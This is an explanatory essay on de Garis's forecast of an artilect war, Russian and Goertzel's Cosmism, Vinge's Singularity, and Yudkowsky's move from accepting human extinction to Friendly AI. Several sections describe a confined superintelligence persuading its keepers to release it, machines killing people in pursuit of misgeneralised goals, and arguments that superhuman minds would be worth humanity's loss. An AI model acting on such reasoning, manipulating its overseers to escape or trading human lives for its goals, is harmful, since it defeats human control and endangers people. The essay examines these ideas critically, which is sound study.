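De Garis compares the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism and expects a similar balance of terror. The United States and the Soviet Union both prepared for a nuclear war but never fought it. He thinks the artilect war would be more passionate because the survival of the species is at stake, though that could also make leaders more careful.

The world government in the 2008 version is another difficulty. De Garis argues that China and the United States will push each other towards artilects because there is no world state to stop them, yet he expects one by the middle of the century, before the war. In the 2001 draft he predicts that a world state would "banish major wars from the planet".

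### If the machines improve too fast

One reader objected that artilects might outgrow humans before the two camps had finished arguing. De Garis says this question made him think more than any other he received. In reply, he defined the "climbing time" as the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the start of its explosive growth. He concedes that if the climbing time is under about five years, there will be no artilect war.

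Most of the steps de Garis predicts would take a long time. Customers would have to see several generations of robots before they became alarmed, and parties, treaties and armies all take years to organise. Arson and assassination would take the least time, since a small group could start as soon as it was frightened enough. For the Terrans to strike first, progress would have to be slow enough for them to prepare, but they would also have to expect that the machines would soon be too strong.

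De Garis thinks the public and governments could start to act within 5 to 10 years, and he expects machines to take at least 10 years, and probably decades, to reach human intelligence. He expects this to be slow because engineers would have to copy the brain piece by piece as neuroscientists worked it out. He admits that this is an assumption, and it looks weaker now that language models hold fluent conversations while much of the brain is still not understood. If machines can reach human intelligence before neuroscientists understand the brain, his main reason for expecting slow progress no longer holds.

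The slow climb also separates his forecast from the films critics compare it to. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of an old Wikipedia article, the British researcher Kevin Warwick called the scenario a "hellish nightmare" of the kind seen in films. But de Garis told Bruno Bayley, in an interview for *Vice*, that he rejects the *Terminator* story of humans against machines because people will take alarm before the machines become really smart. The Wikipedia copy also quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm, who dismissed de Garis's predictions as "entertaining science fiction horror stories" that had caught the media's attention. De Garis did want that attention, but this doesn't show which step in his forecast would fail. Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, rejected the forecast from inside the transhumanist movement, under the subtitle "No Gigadeath War".

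### The gigadeath estimate

De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths by extending a graph. In the 2008 paper, he plots one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then continues the rise to the late twenty-first century.

The projected death toll depends on the curve, which de Garis does not specify. Deaths grew 50- to 100-fold in the 130 years between 1815 and 1945. If they kept multiplying at that rate, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people, and the upper figure is about twice the number now alive. If they instead rose by the same amount each year, a war in 2090 would kill only 100 to 200 million. Three wars are too few to show which curve is right, and the choice of wars also matters. Historians usually estimate that at least 20 million people died in China's Taiping civil war, which ended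 in 1864. Including it would add a toll as high as the First World War's half a century earlier.

The graph also cannot show that an artilect war will happen. De Garis uses "gigadeath" for the typical toll of any major war late in this century, so he would have to predict the same number for a war over water. His simpler reason to expect billions of deaths is that weapons are becoming deadlier. In the 2001 draft, he imagines microscopic robots that destroy human brains or eat every plant on Earth. Such weapons could kill billions regardless of the trend since Napoleon.

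### What the audience votes measure

De Garis expects a bitter war partly because his lecture audiences split evenly when he asks them to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. Listeners can answer only yes or no, and he does not report in the 2008 paper how many people voted or at how many lectures.

The voters came to hear about artilects and have just listened to de Garis, so they don't represent the public. The question also has no option for waiting until someone shows that the machines are safe. A listener who would build them in 200 years but not in 20 has to choose a side, and two people who both want to wait may vote differently. To find out how many people would accept the risk, a pollster would need a random sample and a question with an option to wait.

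De Garis does not expect the split to last. In the 2001 draft, he writes that most people will side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is such a powerful emotion. He admits to drawing the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect" and expects most people to hold a mixture of both views. People who are torn have reason to look for a compromise. De Garis thinks there is none, because humanity either builds artilects or does not. But the Terrans' own limit on machine intelligence is a compromise, which people could set higher or lower and revise later.

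### Would the Cosmists leave Earth?

In the 2008 paper, the Terrans begin a global purge and the Cosmists fight back. Popular summaries sometimes say instead that the Cosmists go into space and leave Earth to the Terrans, which is only partly true even of the 2001 draft.

In the draft, the Cosmists go into space to hide. The Terrans would never agree to let them go, because artilects could return from any distance. De Garis imagines several hundred Cosmists, after earlier attempts to work secretly on Earth, living in an asteroid colony called "Cosmosia" and disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They build artilects and a weapon that can threaten Earth, in case the Terrans discover them. If the Cosmists won a war, they might ignore Earth and continue their work, or return and exterminate the survivors.

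De Garis considers a peaceful ending in which the Cosmists escape and build their artilects, which then leave the solar system for good. He writes that this "might just be the one that happens in reality", but then decides it is unlikely. He argues that billions of Terrans could out-invent a few hundred Cosmists and would eventually build a missile fast enough to catch them.

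## Russian Cosmism and Goertzel's Cosmism

The word "Cosmism" names at least three doctrines, so people can call themselves Cosmists without wanting artilects or expecting a war. Russian Cosmism predates de Garis's version and goes back to a nineteenth-century librarian who wanted to raise the dead. Ben Goertzel published a later philosophy under the same name in 2010. Anyone who meets the word without an explanation, for example as the C in TESCREAL, has to work out which doctrine the writer means.

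### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, believed that humanity should abolish death and bring back everyone who had ever died, which he called the "common task". According to a summary in The Conversation, people would use science to do this, make human nature godlike and finally take control of the cosmos. Fedorov took the idea of resurrection from Christianity, but he expected human beings to carry it out themselves.

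Svetlana Semenova, a literary scholar who discovered Fedorov in 1972, did more than anyone to revive his ideas. In 1982 she edited the first Soviet collection of his works, which had previously existed only in editions of a few hundred copies. Her ideas are often hard to tell from his, according to *Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014)*, an entry in Filosofia, an online encyclopedia of Russian thought.

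Semenova argued that a struggle against death could include everybody, because death is the only enemy all people share. She contrasted it with religions, which promise salvation to their own believers, and with Marxism, which aimed to unite the world but divided people by class. She also saw the struggle as a moral duty, in which children lovingly give life back to their parents.

Semenova considered several ways of resurrecting the dead. The fourth-century theologian Gregory of Nyssa suggested that the soul stays with the scattered particles of its body. The Belarusian physicist Aleksei Maneev thought that the body gives off a "biological field" that survives death and preserves all the information about the organism. Semenova was also open to cloning a person from a single cell, and suggested that memory alone might hold enough information.

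None of these is close to a working method. Mainstream scientists have found no such field. A clone would be a new person with the same genes, like an identical twin born later. Most of the dead are not remembered by anyone alive.

The resurrected would live on sunlight and air, as plants do, and would change their organs or add new ones at will. Semenova thought it absurd to give someone a perfect body in order to punish it forever, so she expected everyone to be saved eventually, though the corrupt might suffer for a while.

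Semenova observed that evolution has always advanced through the harm and death of individuals. She wanted it to continue without harming or killing them, in what she called "blissful becoming". De Garis concludes from the same history that humans may be a stepping stone to something higher. Fedorov held that a higher form of life would neglect its most important duty if it left its ancestors dead.

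The encyclopedia entry raises the political objection that if people could control the outside world at will, one person might impose their wishes on everyone else. Fedorov's followers hope that having death as a common enemy will unite humanity, but people could agree to end death and still fight over the kind of world they would then have to share forever.

### Tsiolkovsky and the settlement of space

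In 1903, the year Fedorov died, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) published a plan for exploring space with rockets. *Astronism, Cosmism and Cosmodeism* (Cometan, 2024) calls it the first scientifically viable proposal of its kind and credits Tsiolkovsky with designs for multistage boosters, space stations and airlocks.

Cometan traces these interests to three years that Tsiolkovsky spent with Fedorov in Moscow from 1873. Cometan is not a neutral historian, since he founded a religion that treats space travel as sacred and regards Russian Cosmism as its forerunner. But The Conversation also describes Tsiolkovsky as building on Fedorov's vision, and the two men's aims fit together. Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have died. If they all came back and nobody died again, they would soon need more room than the Earth has.

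Tsiolkovsky believed that humans or their descendants would settle space, and that doing so would perfect the human race and make it immortal. De Garis also wants intelligence to spread among the stars, but he expects artilects to make the journey.

### Did de Garis borrow the name?

Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky both died before the label "Russian Cosmism" existed. According to The Conversation, a group of Soviet intellectuals applied it in the 1970s to them and to other thinkers, such as the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Goertzel dates the term to the "mid-1800's", which is far too early. Tsiolkovsky, whom he calls the most famous Russian Cosmist, was not born until 1857.

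Fedorov's doctrine is about a century older than de Garis's, but its name is at most two decades older, since de Garis was already writing about "Cosmists" in May 1989. He could have come across the Russian label by then, but in both the 2001 draft and the 2008 paper he derives his own word from "cosmos", meaning the universe. In the 2008 paper he names no Russian thinker and cites only his own book.

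De Garis may still have heard of the Russians, but two people could easily form the same word from "cosmos" independently. His doctrine also suggests that he did not borrow from them. He does not call for raising the dead, reserves immortality for the artilects and finds human preoccupations "pathetic" beside the universe. He and Fedorov both believe that science can create godlike beings and carry them into space, but that idea is too common in science fiction to show influence.

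### *A Cosmist Manifesto*

Goertzel knew of both earlier uses when he chose the name. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010) began in mid-2009 as a few pages of notes, which he expanded into a series of blog posts. In it, he defines his Cosmism as a "practical philosophy" of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. By "practical philosophy" he means a world-view and a set of values that can guide people both now and after technology has transformed their lives.

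Goertzel dedicated the book to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist with whom he had worked in New Jersey. He wrote that he had "rarely met anyone more Cosmist" in attitude, although the two never explicitly discussed Cosmism. The book has a personal link to Soviet science through Turchin, but its link to the Russian Cosmists is weaker. In his short history of the word "Cosmism", Goertzel names only Tsiolkovsky and takes the description of his beliefs from Wikipedia.

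Goertzel says he chose the term "Cosmism" mainly "for lack of a better one". He felt that "transhumanism" put humanity at the centre, while he wanted to write about the universe and minds of every kind. He also associated transhumanism with modest, near-term improvements such as smart drugs and artificial limbs, which he welcomes but does not dwell on in his Cosmism.

Goertzel found the term "Singularitarianism" too narrow because it concentrates on one hypothetical event, and he thought most of his ideas would hold even if change came gradually. He was not rejecting transhumanism or Singularitarianism. He had chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and had been director of research at the Singularity Institute.

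His three main values are joy, growth and choice, to which he gives unusual definitions:

- **Joy** is the feeling of increasing unity, as when separate things come together into a whole.
- **Growth** is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, with enough continuity that the old ones develop instead of simply vanishing.
- **Choice** is the freedom of individual minds to decide for themselves.

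Choice matters most for the comparison with de Garis. Goertzel points out that a universe could contain joy and growth without any individuals, whereas choice requires someone to choose. His definition of growth also counts against replacing people, because a mind has not grown if something better replaces it.

Goertzel adds 27 principles. One is that everything in the universe has some form of awareness, which Tsiolkovsky also believed. Goertzel sets no test for who counts as a Cosmist, and he suspects that nobody else will accept all 27. In his blog draft, *What Is Cosmism?*, he warned that some of them might come across as "gobbledygook".

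Goertzel describes both the Russian and the de Garis versions as "generally harmonious" with his own, "though not precisely identical", and says that everyone is "pushing in the same general direction". He writes that the differences between futurist movements are mainly a matter for future sociologists with too much time on their hands. He was trying to bring people together, so it was reasonable to avoid sectarian quarrels. But the definition of de Garis's Cosmism that he quotes, again from Wikipedia, describes a wish to build strong AI and colonise the universe, which Goertzel could easily agree with, and leaves out the risk of extermination.

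### The Ten Cosmist Convictions

The Convictions began as a post by the Italian futurist Giulio Prisco on the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers. Goertzel edited and extended them. They predict that:

1. Humans will merge with technology, though some will remain human.
2. People will build sentient AI and learn to upload minds, which means copying them from brains into computers.
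3. They will spread to the stars and merge with other species there.
4. They will create virtual worlds in which minds can live.
5. They will learn to engineer space and time.
6. Science will keep most of the promises of religion and eventually resurrect the dead.
7. Intelligent life will steer the evolution of the cosmos.
8. Technology will greatly reduce scarcity.
9. New ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom.
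10. Experience will become far deeper than it is for present-day humans.

Prisco explained that "will" expresses intention and confidence, not inevitability, which makes the list closer to a programme than a forecast. This reading fits the second conviction better than the third, because people can set out to build AI, but they can merge with alien species only if such species exist.

Goertzel's first conviction is the position of de Garis's Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. Goertzel's second conviction includes building sentient machines, so his followers belong to both the Cyborg and Cosmist camps. De Garis's case for artilects does not depend on any human joining them, but Goertzel expects the vast majority of people to transform themselves once they can. Much of the benefit of superhuman intelligence would then go to people alive when it arrives, or to whatever they become.

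Goertzel thinks that whether they would still be the same people depends on how fast they change. In his view, a self survives change if it feels continuous at each stage, but if it changes too fast, one mind in effect dies and another replaces it. He imagines one group giving up continuity to advance very quickly while another transforms itself slowly, and he would let each mind choose. But those who chose to change slowly would then share the world with minds far more powerful than their own.

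The Convictions were circulating before the book came out. In January 2010, *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (Cannon, 2010) compared them with Cannon's own views as a Mormon transhumanist. He agreed with most of them and was especially enthusiastic about resurrecting the dead. He also listed "Cosmist" and "Singularitarian" as separate labels that a transhumanist might adopt, so at least some people in these circles did not treat the words as synonyms.

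### How the three doctrines differ

| | Russian Cosmism | Goertzel's Cosmism | De Garis's Cosmism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must humans survive? | Yes, including those already dead | Nobody should force them out, but their survival has no guarantee | No |
| Are the dead to be raised? | Yes, as a duty | Eventually, as one hope among many | No such aim |
| Who becomes superintelligent? | Humanity becomes godlike; machines are only tools | Machines, and humans who choose to transform themselves | Artilects |
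| Is conflict expected? | No, the task should unite humanity | Possibly, but people should look for ways round it | Yes, a war that kills billions |

Goertzel is closer to de Garis on human survival than his talk of joy suggests. He writes that forcibly abolishing humans would violate the value of choice, and that people who want to stay human should be free to do so. Yet when he imagines a choice between a static, fascist world run by humans and a joyful, free world without any, he picks the second, though he thinks such a choice is extremely unlikely ever to arise. Because he gives every fault to the human world, we cannot infer whether he would give up a decent human world for a somewhat better one without humans.

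Goertzel also writes that any permanent guarantee of human well-being after a Singularity would be "bloody hard to come by". He thinks it is more feasible to nearly guarantee a peaceful "controlled ascent" for people who want to become more than human gradually, but that offers little reassurance to people who do not want to ascend.

Goertzel's principle of choice protects people's right to refuse a transformation of their own minds, but it gives them no veto over the building of superhuman AI. He adds that those who remain human must not diminish the joy, growth and choice of others, which a ban on advanced AI would presumably do. The Terrans' complaint that Cosmists gamble with other people's lives therefore applies to Goertzel too, although he wants builders to give the machines "proper values" first. De Garis thinks nobody can ensure that such values last.

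Somebody once asked Goertzel whether he would keep working if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people. De Garis agonizes over much the same question. Goertzel answered that a path requiring massive destruction is probably a poor one and that a better path can be found. He calls this approach "obsoleting the dilemma", which means changing the situation so that nobody has to make the painful choice. He says that birth control has largely done this for abortion, and that lab-grown meat could do it for the ethics of eating animals.

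The advice is good for anyone who has time to look for another path, but it doesn't help someone who has looked and found none. Goertzel also argues that there is a strong case for moving quickly towards beneficial technologies, because military and other groups are already developing dangerous ones without coordination. Moving quickly, however, leaves less time to find the better path.

Resurrecting the dead matters much more to the Russian Cosmists than to Goertzel. Prisco says in *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism* (2015) that technological resurrection is central to both Russian and modern Cosmism, and he hopes it can bridge science and religion. This describes his own version of Cosmism better than Goertzel's. Resurrection appears in the sixth conviction but not in Goertzel's definition or among his three main values, and Prisco acknowledges that he emphasises it more than Goertzel does.

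Goertzel also thinks that forcing immortality on people who do not want it is nearly as bad as forcing death on people who want to live. Fedorov's task is to resurrect every ancestor, with no exception for those who would not want to return. The living would have to bring the dead back to find out what they wanted.

It is also unclear whether the people brought back would be the ones who died. The sixth conviction describes "copying" the dead "to the future". Elsewhere Goertzel calls building a computer mind from someone's writings and videos an inferior form of uploading, because it replaces the old patterns with similar new ones. Most of the dead left much less behind than that. Unless future science can recover the lost details of their brains, the copies would fall short of Goertzel's own standard for survival, and even further short of Fedorov's hope that children would meet their actual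 parents again.

Goertzel hopes de Garis's war never happens, but he cannot rule out violence between people who want to grow beyond humanity and people who want to preserve it. He reports Kurzweil's reply that such a war would be short because the pro-technology side would have far better weapons. Goertzel sees some truth in this but notes that opponents of technology might ally with a well-equipped splinter group. His 27th principle is that fighting the "enemies" of his Cosmism is probably not the best way to achieve its goals. He prefers the phrase "We versus Us" to "Us versus Them" because both sides express the same human nature.

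### Russian Cosmism against transhumanism

In Russia, some nationalists present Cosmism as the opposite of transhumanism. According to The Conversation, one such group is the Izborsky Club, a conservative think tank founded in 2012 with about 50 members and some funding from the presidential administration. In November 2020, the club devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast. Its writers defined transhumanism as an attempt to free the individual from human nature by joining people to machines, and Russian Cosmism as a quest to make humanity more spiritual, based on a literal reading of the Bible's promises of resurrection.

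The club supports space exploration, Arctic development and even research on improving human abilities, and calls its position "technocratic traditionalism". It wants an authoritarian state to direct this work in defence of "Russian civilization". Its president, the writer Aleksandr Prokhanov, coined the phrase "Cosmism-Leninism" to connect Fedorov's heirs with Soviet industry.

These writers have a political motive for making the gap look wide. They use "transhumanism" loosely enough to include feminism, globalisation and sustainable development, and some Western transhumanists claim Fedorov as a prophet of their search for immortality. Still, the club's objection to joining people with machines directly contradicts Goertzel's first conviction. Two groups that call themselves Cosmist therefore disagree about whether humans should merge with technology, which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's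 belief that everyone using the word is working in the same direction.

The club has also narrowed the Russian tradition by tying Cosmism to the "historical mission" of the Russian people. Semenova, by contrast, valued the common task because it could unite people across nations, though she too became more hostile to the West after the Soviet Union fell. Fedorov's plan would resurrect the ancestors of every nation, including the soldiers who died invading Russia.

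## Vinge's Singularity and the movement named after it

The three doctrines called Cosmism all tell people what to value or work for, but the Singularity began as a forecast by Vernor Vinge, who was uneasy about what he foresaw. The earliest use of the word in this sense that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists is from an article he wrote for *Omni* magazine in 1983, ten years before his 1993 essay. Other people later coined "Singularitarian" and turned the forecast into a cause.

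### Four routes past human intelligence

By the Singularity, Vinge means the arrival of minds more intelligent than people and the runaway change that he expects to follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he describes four ways it could happen:

1. Computers become "awake" and more intelligent than humans.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
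3. People become so closely linked to computers that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, from 2005 to 2030.

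Nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop on how to build a thinking machine, held by Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

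Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Computers would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but chips kept gaining power in other ways, so the leveling off he described did not occur.

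### Why Vinge thought prediction would fail

Vinge's argument starts with how fast problems can be solved. Natural selection can only try out solutions in the world itself, over many generations. Humans can imagine the results of their actions, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could simulate results much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. They could also create even more intelligent minds, each generation sooner than the last. Changes that people had expected to take a million years might then happen within a century.

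Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job is to work out in detail what technology might do. They had once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations ended at "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge thinks von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. In Vinge's view, progress without superhuman minds would only produce more riches than people could absorb.

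But people can sometimes predict what a more intelligent mind will achieve without knowing how. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. Vinge himself makes some predictions about life after the Singularity. He expects superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

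### Confinement, extinction and the best case

Vinge believed that if the Singularity could happen, competition would make it happen despite any ban. He also doubted that people could control a superintelligence once they had built one. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining such machines, either physically or with built-in rules, and examining their output before using it.

Vinge answered the first suggestion by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. An hour of the masters' time would give the prisoner 114 years to think. The prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that also opened the door. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. This holds only if buyers care more about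 ability than about control, as a company or government that fears losing a race might well do.

Vinge writes that the result could be "pretty bad". Human extinction is one possibility, but he can imagine something more frightening, in which superhuman beings might use minds of roughly human ability as components. Some of these minds would only process signals, while others would be very like people, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that today they would be put in a mental hospital.

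In the best case Vinge can imagine, humans become their own successors, and those who choose not to change are treated kindly. Even this troubles him, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop", and one that kept growing might feel little for the person it used to be. He concludes that the new era would be too different to judge by familiar ideas of good and evil. Unlike de Garis's Cosmists, he never claims that superhuman minds would be worth the loss of humanity.

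### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge calls using computers and networks to improve human minds "intelligence amplification". He thinks it is probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because researchers could start from brains that already work instead of having to find out what a mind is and then build one from nothing.

His proposals are mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and programs that let groups think better together than their members could alone. He noted that even a slow link to the brain, at 100 bits per second, would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely.

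Organisers began holding chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers in the late 1990s, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess is only one example, but it suggests that amplifying human intelligence may be easier at first but achieve less in the end.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he gave up that hope, partly because an informal reviewer warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. He ended up sure only that people should consider these projects, and he did not want AI research to receive less money.

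This list of projects is the closest Vinge comes to a programme. He says that people can still influence how the Singularity begins, as a small push can determine where an avalanche starts. But he admits that perhaps nobody knows which push is right, and he did not form a group to study the question.

### How a believer became an activist

Mark Plus, one of several Extropians who liked inventing words, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991. In his list of Extropian terms, More (2001) credits Plus with "evoluture", an organism produced by evolution. "Singularitarian" is not in the list, but More mentions it among the "obvious" words he still had to add, so it was familiar among Extropians by the end of 2001.

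By then the word "Singularitarian" had changed its meaning. It had originally meant someone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted to build a movement and, as the Alignment Forum quotes him, asked Plus for "ownership of the word". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", which excluded people who, like Vinge, were merely confident that it would come.

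Yudkowsky made four of his principles part of the definition. They cover what Singularitarians want to happen, what they must do about it, and whom it must affect:

- **Singularity.** Singularitarians may disagree about what will happen. Some may expect only very fast economic growth, and others may expect to turn the planet into tiny computers. Yudkowsky thought that both should spend their effort in much the same way.
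- **Activism.** Helping when a chance comes along earns 25 per cent on his informal scale, looking for chances earns 50, and planning and creating them earns 80.
- **Ultratechnology.** The Singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology. He told anyone who really wanted to bring about Armageddon to use the name "Armageddonist" instead.
- **Globalism.** The Singularity must be for everybody. Someone who hopes to be the first person to upload their mind and leave everyone else behind is a "posthumanist", in his terms, and not a Singularitarian.

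Globalism does not require that humanity survive. Yudkowsky writes that a Singularitarian may believe the Singularity will exterminate humanity and "go on to better things", provided that the believer expects to die with everyone else. A Cosmist in de Garis's sense who worked on artilects and expected no special treatment would therefore meet the definition. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* describes the early movement as aiming to benefit humanity as a whole. That was certainly its main hope, but the definition also included people who did not share it.

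Yudkowsky put that hope into a separate principle called "Apotheosis", the possibility of endless growth in mind and life for every human being, though he accepted that such a future might be unattainable. It is one of five principles that describe what most Singularitarians think but that members may reject. Another is "Independence", under which each Singularitarian pursues the Singularity as a personal goal, owes no obedience to Vinge, Yudkowsky or any institute, and would carry on even if all the others died.

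"Nonsuppression" forbids trying to stop other people's technologies. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to lead to "a planetwide and very short war", but he opposed regulating it. He argued that a ban in democratic countries would leave the field to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass laws against AI. He preferred to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived.

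### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky already had a plan for doing so, *The Plan to Singularity*, which he announced on 1 January 2000, the date on the Principles. Volunteers would develop AI as open-source software, and this would start an AI industry. The target date was 2010 if they began soon. According to a note later added to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), the creation of the Singularity Institute in July of that year made much of the plan obsolete.

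The movement had a mailing list, and Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* answered common questions about its members and beliefs. The institute meant to build a superintelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile account, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting his team to succeed "probably around 2008 or 2010". It also reports that in 1996 he predicted the Singularity for 2021 and then moved the date to 2025. The 2008 or 2010 estimate is consistent with his published plan, so the critic is not exaggerating the institute's early ambitions.

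### Was the young Yudkowsky a Cosmist?

Some of Yudkowsky's writing from the 1990s sounds very much like de Garis. The usual example is his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he published in November 1996, at age 17. In a message to the Extropians headed *Sites*, he said the essay explained "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity" and gave an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

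Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, which makes it hard to use as evidence of what he believed at a given time. A commenter on LessWrong's *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no version earlier than one updated in 2000, so a line in that version may not be what he wrote at 17. His mailing-list posts are a better guide because their dates are fixed.

In December 1996, another subscriber challenged Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligences, which he called "Powers", would be ethical. In his reply, *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind his interim meaning of life. People do most things for the sake of something else, he argued. They cross a room to get a tissue, and they want the tissue to stop an itch. These reasons eventually end in goals that come from evolution or upbringing, which nobody has justified. A mind that questioned all its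 goals would look for one that justified itself, and if such a goal existed, it would apply to every mind. Yudkowsky had not found it, so he proposed to create a mind that could find it.

Yudkowsky wrote that if human lives have objective meaning, the Powers will know and respect it, and that if they have none, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether "we get ground up for spare atoms". Read alone, the remark about atoms sounds like Cosmism, but he went on to say that he believed human lives do have meaning and that the Powers "won't knock us off". De Garis's Cosmist accepts a risk of extermination, whereas Yudkowsky at this point thought there was hardly any.

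Less than two years later he had lost that confidence. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had got "large chunks" of *Staring into the Singularity* wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he now thought they might take people apart for atoms anyway, if efficiency required it. He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, his family and the whole human race. He asked, "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater"? He added that his dedication would be much the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent.

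Yudkowsky repeated the idea in the Principles, writing that even if people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate them, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all humanity could share. De Garis asks himself almost the same question, about deaths that are certain, and cannot answer it, whereas Yudkowsky was prepared to say yes, at least in writing.

Yudkowsky was therefore very close to Cosmism in what he would accept, but for different reasons. De Garis's Cosmist would risk human extinction even if people could otherwise live on for millions of years, because in the Cosmist's view never building artilects would be a tragedy. Yudkowsky compared the Shiva-Singularity with dying of old age or in a nanotechnology war. He believed that humanity would eventually create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and that building superintelligence quickly was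 its best chance of survival. He also trusted the Powers to be ethical, so he thought that if they did kill everyone, it would be for something that really was better. De Garis does not assume that artilects would be ethical.

### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky's early argument depended on two assumptions: that human deaths would not matter unless some objective standard of value made them matter, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the right thing to do and then do it. He later gave up both, but not at the same time.

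He was already giving up the first in the Principles, which he revised until April 2001. He recalls being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and says that the invention of Friendly AI has made things "a bit more complicated". He still refuses to hope for anything that would go against an ultimate good, but he says that if there turns out to be no objective morality, Apotheosis is the meaning he would choose. In 1996 he had concluded from the same possibility that it would not matter if people died, but by 2001 he wanted them to live and flourish whether or not objective morality existed.

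Yudkowsky's later views contradict the second assumption. When the economist Bryan Caplan questioned his fears about AI, Yudkowsky replied with a list of theses and asked which ones Caplan denied. According to one, a machine can direct its intelligence towards almost any goal, and "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth will have some motive to act on it. If it is false, a machine could understand why killing people is wrong and still have no motive to avoid it.

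This also removes the reason Yudkowsky had given for hurrying. In 2000 he preferred superintelligence to a superweapon because "at least intelligence can have conscience". If intelligence doesn't guarantee a conscience, a superintelligence built in haste may be just as deadly as the weapon it was supposed to prevent. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he described his belief that a superintelligence would automatically do right as one of his worst mistakes.

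### Friendly AI

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence designed to remain beneficial to humans as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to describe the design such a machine would need. He argued that creating a mind at or above the human level also raises the question of whether that mind will help or harm the world.

The case for working on this rests partly on the thesis that intelligence does not determine goals. Another thesis in the list he gave Caplan is that a machine need not hate people to kill them. His example is a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have nothing against people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

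Teaching a machine to like good things may not solve the problem. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky imagines programmers who train an AI to value happiness by showing it pictures of smiling people. At first it makes real people smile, and the method seems to work. When it becomes intelligent enough to invent molecular nanotechnology, it fills the universe with molecular smiley faces, which fit what it learned just as well and can be made in far greater numbers. More intelligence would not correct the error, because by the values the machine learned, there is no error. Yudkowsky concludes that people may have to get this right the first time they build something more intelligent than themselves.

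The built-in rules that Vinge rejected would restrain a machine that wants to do what they forbid, whereas a Friendly AI would want the right things and so have no reason to look for a way round the rules. In 1996 Yudkowsky opposed programming anything like Asimov's laws of robotics into an AI because he feared they would get in the way of its ethics. He kept some of that worry in the Principles, where he says that a Friendly AI should be at least as good at moral philosophy as humans are, because people in every earlier age made moral mistakes that they could not see. He also favoured a version of Friendly AI that would respect the choices of every sentient mind.

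Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", and one can accept this without sharing Yudkowsky's alarm. The smiley-face story depends on a machine becoming vastly more capable before anyone notices what it has really learned. If progress came in small steps, programmers might see a less powerful machine pasting smiles onto photographs and correct it. Yudkowsky would answer that good behaviour in a weak machine proves little, because the machine cannot yet do anything worse. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems before building stronger ones.

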